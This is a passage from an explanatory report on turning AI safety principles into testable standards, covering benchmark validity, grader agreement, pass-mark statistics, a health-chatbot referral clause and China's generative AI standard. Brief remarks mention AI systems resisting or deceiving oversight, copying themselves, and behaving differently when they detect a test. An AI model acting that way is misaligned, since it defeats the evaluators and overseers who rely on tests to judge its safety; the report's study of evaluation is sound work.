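NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published for comment in August 2026, starts from the particular use instead. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organise; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesise and interrogate. An organisation first states what it needs to know. It then builds an assessment from "events" and "tools" that generate data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital might stage a simulated clinic as an event, use software that checks transcripts as a tool, and gather data on missed emergencies.

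The draft does not list tests that every system must pass. NIST took the same approach in an earlier outline for a testing standard, where it declined to prescribe methods because they were changing so fast. Marks, a compliance consultant, welcomes the flexibility. He reports that the draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. He advises managers to ask what any evaluation did not test.

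The framework should help an organisation with the early steps, which COMPL-AI largely had to skip. It is less suitable for enforcement, because two hospitals could follow it carefully and still assess the same chatbot in ways that can't be compared, and a vendor could design an assessment that its product was sure to pass. A sector committee could avoid both problems by using the four stages to design a single assessment and then adopting it as a fixed standard.

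### Scores that two assessors might not share

Other drafters promise scores that buyers can compare. The draft standard P8000.1 would give an AI system seven scores, for principles such as transparency and technical robustness. IEEE reports that the working group approved a first version in April 2026. IEEE intends the method as a basis for rating services and certification. P8000.1 developed from a joint specification that the IEEE Standards Association (2024) presented as a more nuanced alternative to pass or fail.

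One source for that specification was the VDE document by Hauschke and Hildebrandt, which grades products from A to G on a long list of questions. P8000.1 may use different wording, but the VDE document shows what makes grading reliable or unreliable. One question is whether the system copes with changing environments and outliers. For an A, the system must "gracefully track and monitor changes" and offer ways to adapt. For a B, it must "reasonably adhere" to changes, and for a C, it must cope only in a subdomain. Two assessors could easily disagree about where "gracefully" ends and "reasonably" begins. They might also be unsure how to grade a system that works equally well in rain and sunshine without tracking anything.

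By contrast, the question about renewable energy for data centres has numerical grades: at least 99% for a B, 80% for a C, 60% for a D and so on. Two assessors with the same electricity records would nearly always give the same grade, provided they had settled whether purchased green certificates count.

Combining the grades creates another problem. An A is worth 0 points and a G is worth 6, and the assessor averages the points and rounds the result "to the next integer". This could mean rounding up or rounding to the nearest whole number, and the example in the text, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both. An average of 1.25 would be a C if rounded up and a B if rounded to the nearest whole number.

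*AIWS Trust Standards* (2026), from the US-based think tank Boston Global Forum, sets out a single rating from 0 to 100. Assessors score each of eight standards from 0 to 10 on design, operation and evidence, weighted 25%, 35% and 40%, and then take a weighted sum. The first standard is that "AI systems must be safe and reliable for their intended use." Its measure for operation is the failure rate in deployment, but the rubric does not define a failure or link any rate to a score.

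The rubric describes both 7 and 8 as "Adequate and Verified". Suppose two assessors agree that this description fits a system in every respect, but one always writes 7 and the other always writes 8. The first assessor's rating is 70, which makes the system "conditionally trusted" and requires the provider to draw up an improvement plan within 90 days. The second assessor's rating is 80, which makes the system "fully trusted".

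Another clause, for frontier and self-improving systems, requires that a system have "no incentive or capacity to resist, disable, or deceive its oversight". A strict assessor would fail any model that can write a false sentence, while a lenient one would pass any model that had not been caught deceiving anyone. This matters because a system that fails this standard cannot rise above the third of four tiers.

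Some AIWS clauses are much easier to test. One requires independent review before a provider deploys changes that a system has made to itself, and two assessors would probably agree on whether a review took place. In high-risk settings such as emergency healthcare, a system must score at least 7 on every part of three standards. The difference between a 6 and a 7 depends largely on whether an independent party has confirmed the result, which assessors can look up.

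### From "safe" to a clause about emergencies

Drafters can apply the six steps to the principle "A health chatbot shall be safe", which is no easier to test than Article 15. In this invented example, the chatbot answers adults' questions about their symptoms.

The value is safety, and the harm to prevent is a delay in treating somebody who needs emergency care. Leaks of medical records and wrong advice about doses would need separate clauses. The construct is emergency referral, meaning the chatbot's ability to send people to emergency care when their messages describe urgent symptoms. The chatbot does not have to diagnose these people.

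The observable sign is a reply that tells the user to call the emergency number or go to an emergency department now. Drafters also need to count how often the chatbot sends people who don't need emergency care. If 20 of every 1,000 users need it, a chatbot that sends everybody to hospital would catch all 20 but also send 980 people unnecessarily. The clause therefore needs two metrics, as in Bisconti and Galisai's sketch for triage. A chatbot with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 19 of the 20 and send 98 others unnecessarily.

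Emergency doctors with no ties to the provider could write the test cases and keep them secret. Two doctors would label each case as urgent or not without seeing each other's answers. The laboratory should report the results separately for cases on which they disagree, because discarding those cases would make the test easier than real life. Tamponi and colleagues' questions about disturbances also apply here, so some cases should contain spelling mistakes, some should play down the symptoms, and some should mention the chest pain only in the third message. The laboratory should test the version that the public uses, with the same settings.

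The chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so the laboratory should run each case five times. The drafters have to say how to score those runs. If the chatbot has a 95% chance of giving the right referral in each run, independently of the others, it will average 95% but get all five runs right in only about 77% of urgent cases. The average is the better metric here because a user normally receives one reply, though the report should also list the cases with inconsistent results.

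The evidence should include every transcript, the case labels, the assessors' decisions, the dates and the exact version of the model and its instructions. The clause could then read:

> When an independent laboratory tests the chatbot under Annex B, the chatbot shall direct the user to emergency care in at least *X*% of runs of urgent cases and in no more than *Y*% of runs of non-urgent cases. A reply directs the user to emergency care if, within its first 50 words and without conditions, it tells the user to call the emergency number or go to an emergency department now. The provider shall repeat the test before releasing a version with a different model, instructions or safety filter, and shall keep the records listed in Annex C.

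A horizontal standard could set the rules on repeated runs and records, and a health standard would supply the cases, the definition of a referral and the values of *X* and *Y*.

Before adopting the clause, the committee should give two assessors the same set of replies and compare their verdicts. Under the original wording, they might have disagreed about whether the reply "Chest pain has many causes, but go to hospital if it gets worse" was safe. Both would reject it under the new clause, because the advice is conditional. They might still disagree about "You need to see a doctor right away", which is urgent but does not mention emergency care. The committee could settle that by adding a list of accepted and rejected phrases to Annex B, and then repeat the trial with new replies.

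## Checking that a test measures what it claims to measure

Before choosing *X* and *Y*, the committee has to check the test's reliability (whether repeating the measurement gives the same result) and its construct validity (whether the score reflects the property the test is supposed to measure). A bathroom scale that always shows 5 kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Similarly, two assessors can agree on every verdict and still measure the wrong thing. Doctors write the test cases for the emergency-referral clause, and they tend to describe symptoms clearly and in order. A chatbot could do well on these messages and badly on the vague, rambling ones that worried people send.

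Many published benchmarks come with little evidence of validity. In 2025, Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with neither an argument nor data to show that they measured what they were meant to. A contested definition is not necessarily a fault, since any test of fairness, for example, has to use one. Missing justification is more serious, because a committee that adopts such a benchmark has to do the validation itself.

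### Covering the whole concept

The easiest check is to list the parts of the construct and count the test cases for each. Suppose 150 of the 200 urgent cases in the referral test involve chest pain and only 10 involve strokes. A chatbot could miss every stroke and still score 95%.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined which risks 210 safety benchmarks cover. They found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Another 33 searched for new variants of partly understood risks. Five dealt with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom appear in safety tests, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

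Some imbalance is unavoidable, because nobody can write a pass mark for a failure they haven't imagined. But a standard can combine a fixed test with an open-ended search by outsiders, and list the risks that the fixed test leaves out. Yu and colleagues recommend such a list and found that only about a third of the benchmarks were explicit about which risks they leave out.

Coverage can also be poor across a whole field. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the AI Act's categories of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 62% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31% concerned reliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself, so a regulator who relied on public benchmarks alone would have had no evidence about those abilities.

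### Predicting what happens in use

To check whether the referral test predicts real outcomes, a committee could rank ten chatbots already on the market by test score. Doctors would then read a sample of each chatbot's real conversations, with the users' consent, and rank the chatbots by how often they failed to send an urgent case to hospital. If the two rankings differed widely, the test would be a poor guide to safety in use.

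This kind of evidence is expensive, and most safety benchmarks rely on a proxy instead. A common one is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a bad score on a proxy need not halve the harm. They suggest a partial correction that takes account of how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind.

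Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common as those about self-harm. Although the refusal rates look similar, combining them with how common each kind of request was gives about 11 harmful answers on self-harm per million requests and about 69 on hate or toxicity.

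The correction assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test. It also leaves out severity, even though the 11 answers might do more damage than the 69. Most benchmarks ignore severity too. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 they reviewed relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

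Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can also mislead because a language model often plays the customer. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A committee that used simulated patients to test a health chatbot would need to repeat part of the test with real people who speak in different ways.

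### Comparing a test with other tests

Two tests of the same property should rank systems in a similar order, and tests of different properties should agree less. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on them, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

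Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly produced similar rankings. But the rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched each other, so the two labels may not stand for separate abilities. Many pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusal or detecting unsafe content, produced unrelated or even reversed rankings, so a standard on bias has to name the test it requires.

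BBQ, a widely used test of bias, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. It presents short social situations, such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together", followed by questions such as who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype, but it might also just reason badly. BBQ's accuracy score had an average correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. A legal pass mark based on it might therefore reward better reasoning without reducing stereotyping.

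The way a benchmark is graded can affect its results more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Rankings were especially similar among benchmarks in which a language model grades free-text answers. A committee that wants to check its test against a second one should therefore choose one with a different format.

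Some tests did behave as their designers intended. Benchmarks for over-refusal, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, ranked models in nearly the reverse order of benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. The referral clause sets separate limits on missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals for a similar reason, since reducing one can increase the other.

Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and "safety" may be a similar composite. Strong agreement can mislead too, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, found that a standard statistical method from psychology mainly measured the models' size. Kearns built an alternative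 in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. It predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on size trends. A committee without a statistician could more simply compare models of roughly equal size.

Desai and colleagues published all their results, so the makers of a new test can run it on some of the same models and compare the scores with the published ones to see which established benchmarks it resembles.

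### Repeating the measurement

Running a test repeatedly shows whether a system fails predictably. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The other has a 30% chance of failing each task, so its owner can't know which results to check. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running every task several times to tell such agents apart. The researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. They call these findings preliminary, and newer models may differ.

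Graders can disagree as well. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide when one verdict is rare. Suppose two graders each mark 5 of 100 replies as unsafe, but only one reply appears on both lists. They agree on 92 replies, which sounds impressive. But two people who each marked 5 replies at random would agree on about 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for this:

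κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Caban looked for statistics of this kind in 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported none. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion across the field could be quite different, and five of the 55 did no rating of their own. The omission still matters because automated graders can be much worse than people. In one study that Caban cites, two human graders agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.84. Measured against the human verdicts, a language model reached 0.57, a panel of three models 0.43, and a program that searched for particular strings of text only 0.05. The referral clause relies on recognising phrases such as "call the emergency number", so the committee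 should check any automatic phrase-matching against doctors' verdicts.

Caban proposes a minimum agreement between graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a product may be sold or complies with the law. Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but can handle more graders and missing ratings. These minimums are judgments, but a committee that adopts them in advance cannot later describe a poor result as good enough.

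Caban also argues that faults multiply as a test moves from its tasks to its simulated users and then to its graders. If the three stages have validities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the whole test has a validity of at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb. The three numbers measure different things and the faults may not be independent, so the product is best treated as a warning that three tolerable stages can make a poor test.

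The way a test is set up can also change its results. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where a free-text answer had to match the expected wording exactly, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies, but a standard still needs to specify the prompt as well as the questions.

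### From these questions to all similar questions

A score of 90% can describe how a system did on the questions in a test, or estimate how it would do on all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

Repeating a test on the same cases doesn't always reduce the uncertainty in its result. Suppose a chatbot faces 100 urgent cases five times each and always gets the same 90 right. Its accuracy on this set is exactly 90%, however often the laboratory repeats the test. But another 100 cases might contain more or fewer of the kind it fails, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on all such cases runs from about 84% to 96%. If a second chatbot has a 90% chance of success on every case, the same test gives an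 interval of only about 87% to 93%. More runs on the same cases would narrow the second interval, but only more cases would narrow the first.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that separates a system's ability from the difficulty of each question. A simple version is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

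where *p* is the chance that the system answers the question correctly, *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. The model is "mixed" because it gives each system its own fixed ability but treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. Averaging *p* over that whole population gives the generalised accuracy.

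Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). The mixed models gave much the same generalised accuracies as simple averages, but often with narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider class. A buyer who chose the higher scorer in such a pair might gain nothing in practice.

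The models also showed patterns that averages hide. The language models scored about 83% on both of two sets of BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, while their answers to the same argument question varied more from run to run. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Doctors who sort referral cases into easy and difficult ones may be equally poor judges of which cases will be difficult for a chatbot.

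This method relies on extra assumptions, above all that the questions resemble a random sample of the wider class. If doctors invent all the cases, the result applies to the kinds of cases doctors invent. A standard should therefore name the population it covers, such as "messages from adults who needed emergency care within 24 hours", and explain how the test makers sampled from it.

### Guidance for evaluators

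Official guidance on these matters is new and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. In their comments, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to treat consistency and robustness as goals of evaluation in their own right, and to warn readers that higher accuracy does not imply either.

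The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The group, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, the British member. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

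Much of its advice would fit easily into a standard. Evaluators should define the construct before testing, justify their choice of tasks, and compare a sample of automated grades with human ones. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version and settings. If they adjust prompts to improve a model's performance, they should use one set of questions for the adjustment and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final result. It also warns that models may behave differently when the input contains signs that they are being tested.

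The document does not explain how to build a test or interpret its results, and it does not cover agents or attempts to break a model's safeguards. Nearly all its provisions are recommendations. But the network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires a demonstration that evaluations are valid and reproducible. Guidance like this could help settle what counts as such a demonstration.

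NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for comments by 22 February on another draft in NIST's series. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. "SI" apparently stands for superintelligence.

### Leaked questions and blind tests

A valid test can stop being valid if its questions end up in a system's training data. Suppose a medical chatbot would get 80% of unfamiliar cases right but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will score 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 80% = 86%. The extra 6 points don't reflect how well it would handle a new patient's case, but they could be enough for it to pass.

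Test questions can leak into training data by accident, since developers train models on large parts of the internet. Commercial relationships can also create doubts about a test. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organisations kept the funding quiet until the launch and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had no good way to check.

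A blind test avoids much of the problem because the developer never sees the questions. In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out a road map for such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish the scores with their uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests. The programme launched with results from one model and three tests, which concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. The programme is a promising model for a regulator, but its current tests are of little use to a committee that needs a safety test.

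When a test is kept secret, outsiders cannot find its faulty questions. The Princeton researchers found wrong answer keys in a popular customer-service benchmark, which made agents look overconfident when they were right. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish every question, response and score wherever this is legal and ethical, because people cannot tell from a total score whether a model improved, memorised the answers or exploited a badly written question. To show that publishing such data is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

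A standards committee can get most of the benefit of both policies by keeping the current cases secret, giving independent auditors the full results, and publishing the cases it has replaced, along with all the responses. Developers would learn what the old cases looked like, which is a problem only if the new ones are near copies.

### Is measurement ready to carry legal consequences?

Opponents of regulation can use these studies to argue that legislators should wait until researchers have better tests. If benchmarks with the same label give conflicting results about which model is less biased, a fine or a sales ban based on one of them is hard to defend. A bad test can also do harm once it becomes law, because companies will design their products to pass it, and a company whose product injures someone can cite its certificate in its defense.

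Waiting has drawbacks too, because it would leave the AI Act's duties as vague as they are now. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article published by the OECD, describes an emerging consensus that the gap must be closed promptly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against safety evaluation, but they intend the findings to strengthen it. Researchers also need results from many systems to validate a test, and companies may not supply them unless required to.

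Regulators would do better to judge each test separately and to treat failing differently from passing. If a chatbot tells someone with clear signs of a stroke to rest and see how they feel tomorrow, the reply is a fault whatever the chatbot's average score. A regulator could reasonably act on repeated failures like this now, provided that doctors agree on the verdicts and the laboratory can reproduce them. Failing the bias benchmark BBQ, by contrast, might only show that a model reasons poorly, so it is a weak basis for penalizing bias.

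A pass needs more evidence, because it is meant to inform the public about all the cases that nobody tested. Before a pass earns a legal benefit such as a presumption of conformity, the test should cover the main parts of what it claims to measure and have some record of predicting real outcomes. Few current safety benchmarks could meet that condition. Where a test falls short, the law could still require developers to run it and give regulators the detailed results, without setting a pass mark. This would cost developers money, and some might treat it as a formality, but it would produce the data needed to validate the test. If the referral test then ranked ten chatbots in much the same order as doctors did after reading the chatbots' real conversations, the committee would have good grounds for letting a pass count in a provider's favour.

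## Setting the pass mark and the number of test cases

A committee with a validated test still has to choose the pass mark and the number of test cases. It has to choose them together, because a pass mark of 90% means little on a test with ten questions. Many AI standards give neither number. China's national standard for public generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, gives both, so it is possible to calculate how often it would pass systems that should fail.

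### The numbers in China's standard

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services such as chatbots and image generators. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as promoting terrorism or inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, concern services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. The standard is partly a tool for political censorship, but the statistics of its tests would be the same for any other subject.

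The developer builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them. All the figures in the table except the pass marks are minimums.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software to check | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
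| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The bank for safe content needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. Developers should refresh the banks at least once a month.

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the test of questions it should refuse, and probably the safe-content test, but it would fail the test of questions it should answer. This last set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

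The 90% mark is a "shall" requirement in the main text. The sample sizes, the 95% and 5% marks, the monthly updates and the list of risks appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference". On paper, a developer could therefore test 100 questions instead of 1,000 and still claim to have met the 90% mark. The standard's predecessor, TC260-003, which the same committee released in February 2024, was firmer. In CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the sample sizes and all three marks are requirements in the main text, and the list of risks is normative. But a developer that failed some provisions could still report that it had "partially met" the requirements.

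### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, so it is not binding by itself. Its force comes from China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, which require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities.

In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how filing worked in 2024, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers. The developer submits a report on its own assessment, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. It also gives officials an account so they can test the model before release. If the officials are dissatisfied, the developer adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. Scholars disagree about whether to call this a registration or a licence,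 but the difference is small for a company, because it cannot launch its chatbot until the officials accept the filing.

Officials may also expect more than the published numbers. *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of a 2024 draft of the standard, cites advice from NetEase, which sells compliance services. NetEase said that provincial regulators often demanded higher scores, and it recommended a refusal rate of at least 97% and a bank of at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported in July 2024 that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

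By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use already filed models had completed a simpler registration. The authorities publish only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many developers fail or give up.

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also says it is unclear how far companies will follow such standards. These doubts are probably most serious for the rules on training data. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the authorities would struggle to enforce the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright, and companies might conceal what they used.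 A chatbot's answers are easier to check, because officials can simply ask it questions.

### How often the wrong system passes

A system can pass or fail by luck, depending on which questions the tester draws. Suppose each answer has the same chance *p* of being acceptable, independently of the others. If a pass requires at least *m* acceptable answers to *n* questions, the binomial distribution gives

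P(pass) = Σ (from *k* = *m* to *n*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. The table applies this to a mark of 90%.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 100 questions | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | Almost zero |
| 88% | 33% | 3% |
| 90% | 58% | 53% |
| 92% | 82% | 99% |

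If the pass mark is 90%, a system that answers acceptably 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions. With 100 questions, it passes a third of the time, and a system that answers acceptably 92% of the time fails almost one time in five. The sample size in the appendix therefore matters as much as the pass mark in the main text. A system exactly at the mark passes about half the time, whatever the sample size.

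Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If a developer can draw ten fresh samples and report the best result, the 88% system has about a 24% chance of passing at least once with 1,000 questions per sample, and a 98% chance with 100. A standard should require developers to report every attempt and limit how many they can make without changing the system.

These calculations, like NIST's generalised accuracy, assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. Chinese developers write their own question banks, and if a bank's questions are easy, drawing more of them does not correct for that.

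A perfect score can mislead too. A system that fails on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 questions can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* questions with no failures, the limit is about 3/*n*. Showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 conversations would therefore take about 30,000 test conversations with no failures. For very harmful failures this rare, a committee may do better to require safeguards that an assessor can inspect.

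### Failures that an average hides

A category with 20 questions makes up 1% of a bank of 2,000. A model could fail every question in nine such categories, including defamation and privacy, and still score 91% overall if it made no other mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about ten from each category. Even if all ten answers were acceptable, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in that category.

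Real models vary this much between categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) measured how often models refused harmful requests and found weaknesses in categories that Chinese regulations cover but US ones do not, such as adult content and defamation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested how 22 models handled safety in physical settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a risk rate of 69% overall, but 76% on complying with safety rules. Most models did better on protecting equipment and surroundings than on following safety rules.

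Giving each category its own pass mark, the obvious remedy, would fail nearly every model if the marks were strict and there were many categories. To show with 95% confidence that a category's failure rate is below 5%, a tester could ask 59 questions and allow no failures. Across 31 categories, that makes 1,829 questions. A good model that fails 1% of questions would fail about 18 of these on average, so it would almost certainly fail the test.

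A committee can avoid this by combining a strict overall mark with a looser minimum in each category. Suppose it requires 80% in each of the 31 categories, with 50 questions per category. A model that gives acceptable answers 95% of the time in every category would miss any of these minimums in fewer than one test in 1,000. A model that gives acceptable answers on defamation only 60% of the time would fail that category's minimum in more than 99% of tests. At 70%, it would still meet the minimum about 8% of the time, so the most dangerous categories need more questions and a higher minimum.

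### Numbers for the health chatbot

The emergency-referral clause still needs values for *X*, the minimum share of urgent cases referred, and *Y*, the maximum share of non-urgent cases referred. The committee can base *X* on four decisions instead of picking a round number: what level of performance is unacceptable, what level is clearly good, how often it can tolerate passing a chatbot at the unacceptable level, and how often it can tolerate failing one at the good level.

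Suppose the committee decides that catching 90% of urgent cases is too few and catching 95% is good. It wants to pass a 90% chatbot no more than 5% of the time, and fail a 95% chatbot no more than 5% of the time. The number of cases it needs is roughly

*n* = [(*z*ₐ√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*_b√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

where *p*₀ is the unacceptable level and *p*₁ the good one. The values *z*ₐ and *z*_b depend on the tolerated chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a chatbot, and both are 1.645 for a chance of 5%. Here *n* comes to about 290. With 300 urgent cases and *X* set at 93%, a chatbot passes if it catches at least 279. The exact binomial calculation gives the 90% chatbot a 4.6% chance of passing and the 95% chatbot a 4.9% chance of failing.

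With 100 cases instead of 300 and the same pass mark, the test would pass the bad chatbot 21% of the time and fail the good one 13% of the time. It would take about 1,500 cases to tell a 93% chatbot from a 95% one as reliably as the 300-case test tells the bad chatbot from the good one. Running each of the 300 cases five times, as the clause requires, is not equivalent to running 1,500 different cases.

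For *Y*, suppose the committee accepts unnecessary referrals in 10% of non-urgent cases but not in 15%. With 500 cases and a limit of 12%, a chatbot at 15% would pass about 3% of the time and one at 10% would fail about 6% of the time. A chatbot that is good on both measures then has about an 11% chance of failing at least one. The committee could allow one retest with new cases, but this would nearly double the chance that a bad chatbot passes.

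The urgent cases also need a minimum score for each type of emergency. If the 300 cases cover six types equally, each type has 50 cases and the 80% minimum is workable. But a chatbot that misses one stroke in five could meet that minimum, so the committee might well ask doctors for another 100 stroke cases and set a higher minimum for strokes.

### Where the tolerable levels come from

The formula turns the two levels into a sample size, but a committee has to choose the levels first. It can start from human performance, the best current system, the tolerable amount of harm, or the technology people already use.

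The laboratory could set a human baseline by giving the same urgent messages to nurses who answer a medical helpline. This makes sense if the chatbot replaces the nurses, but the result depends on which nurses take part and how much time they have. If they catch 92 of 100 cases, their true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. If most of the chatbot's users would otherwise have asked nobody, requiring it to match a nurse may set the pass mark needlessly high. Yoo's proposal to judge risk against what happens without the AI would set it lower.

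The best current system shows what is technically possible. If the leading chatbot catches 97% of urgent cases, a committee can reasonably ask why others catch only 90%. But the best system may still be too dangerous, and a pass mark copied from it could exclude all its competitors. Its performance is a better guide to the good level, *p*₁, than to the unacceptable one.

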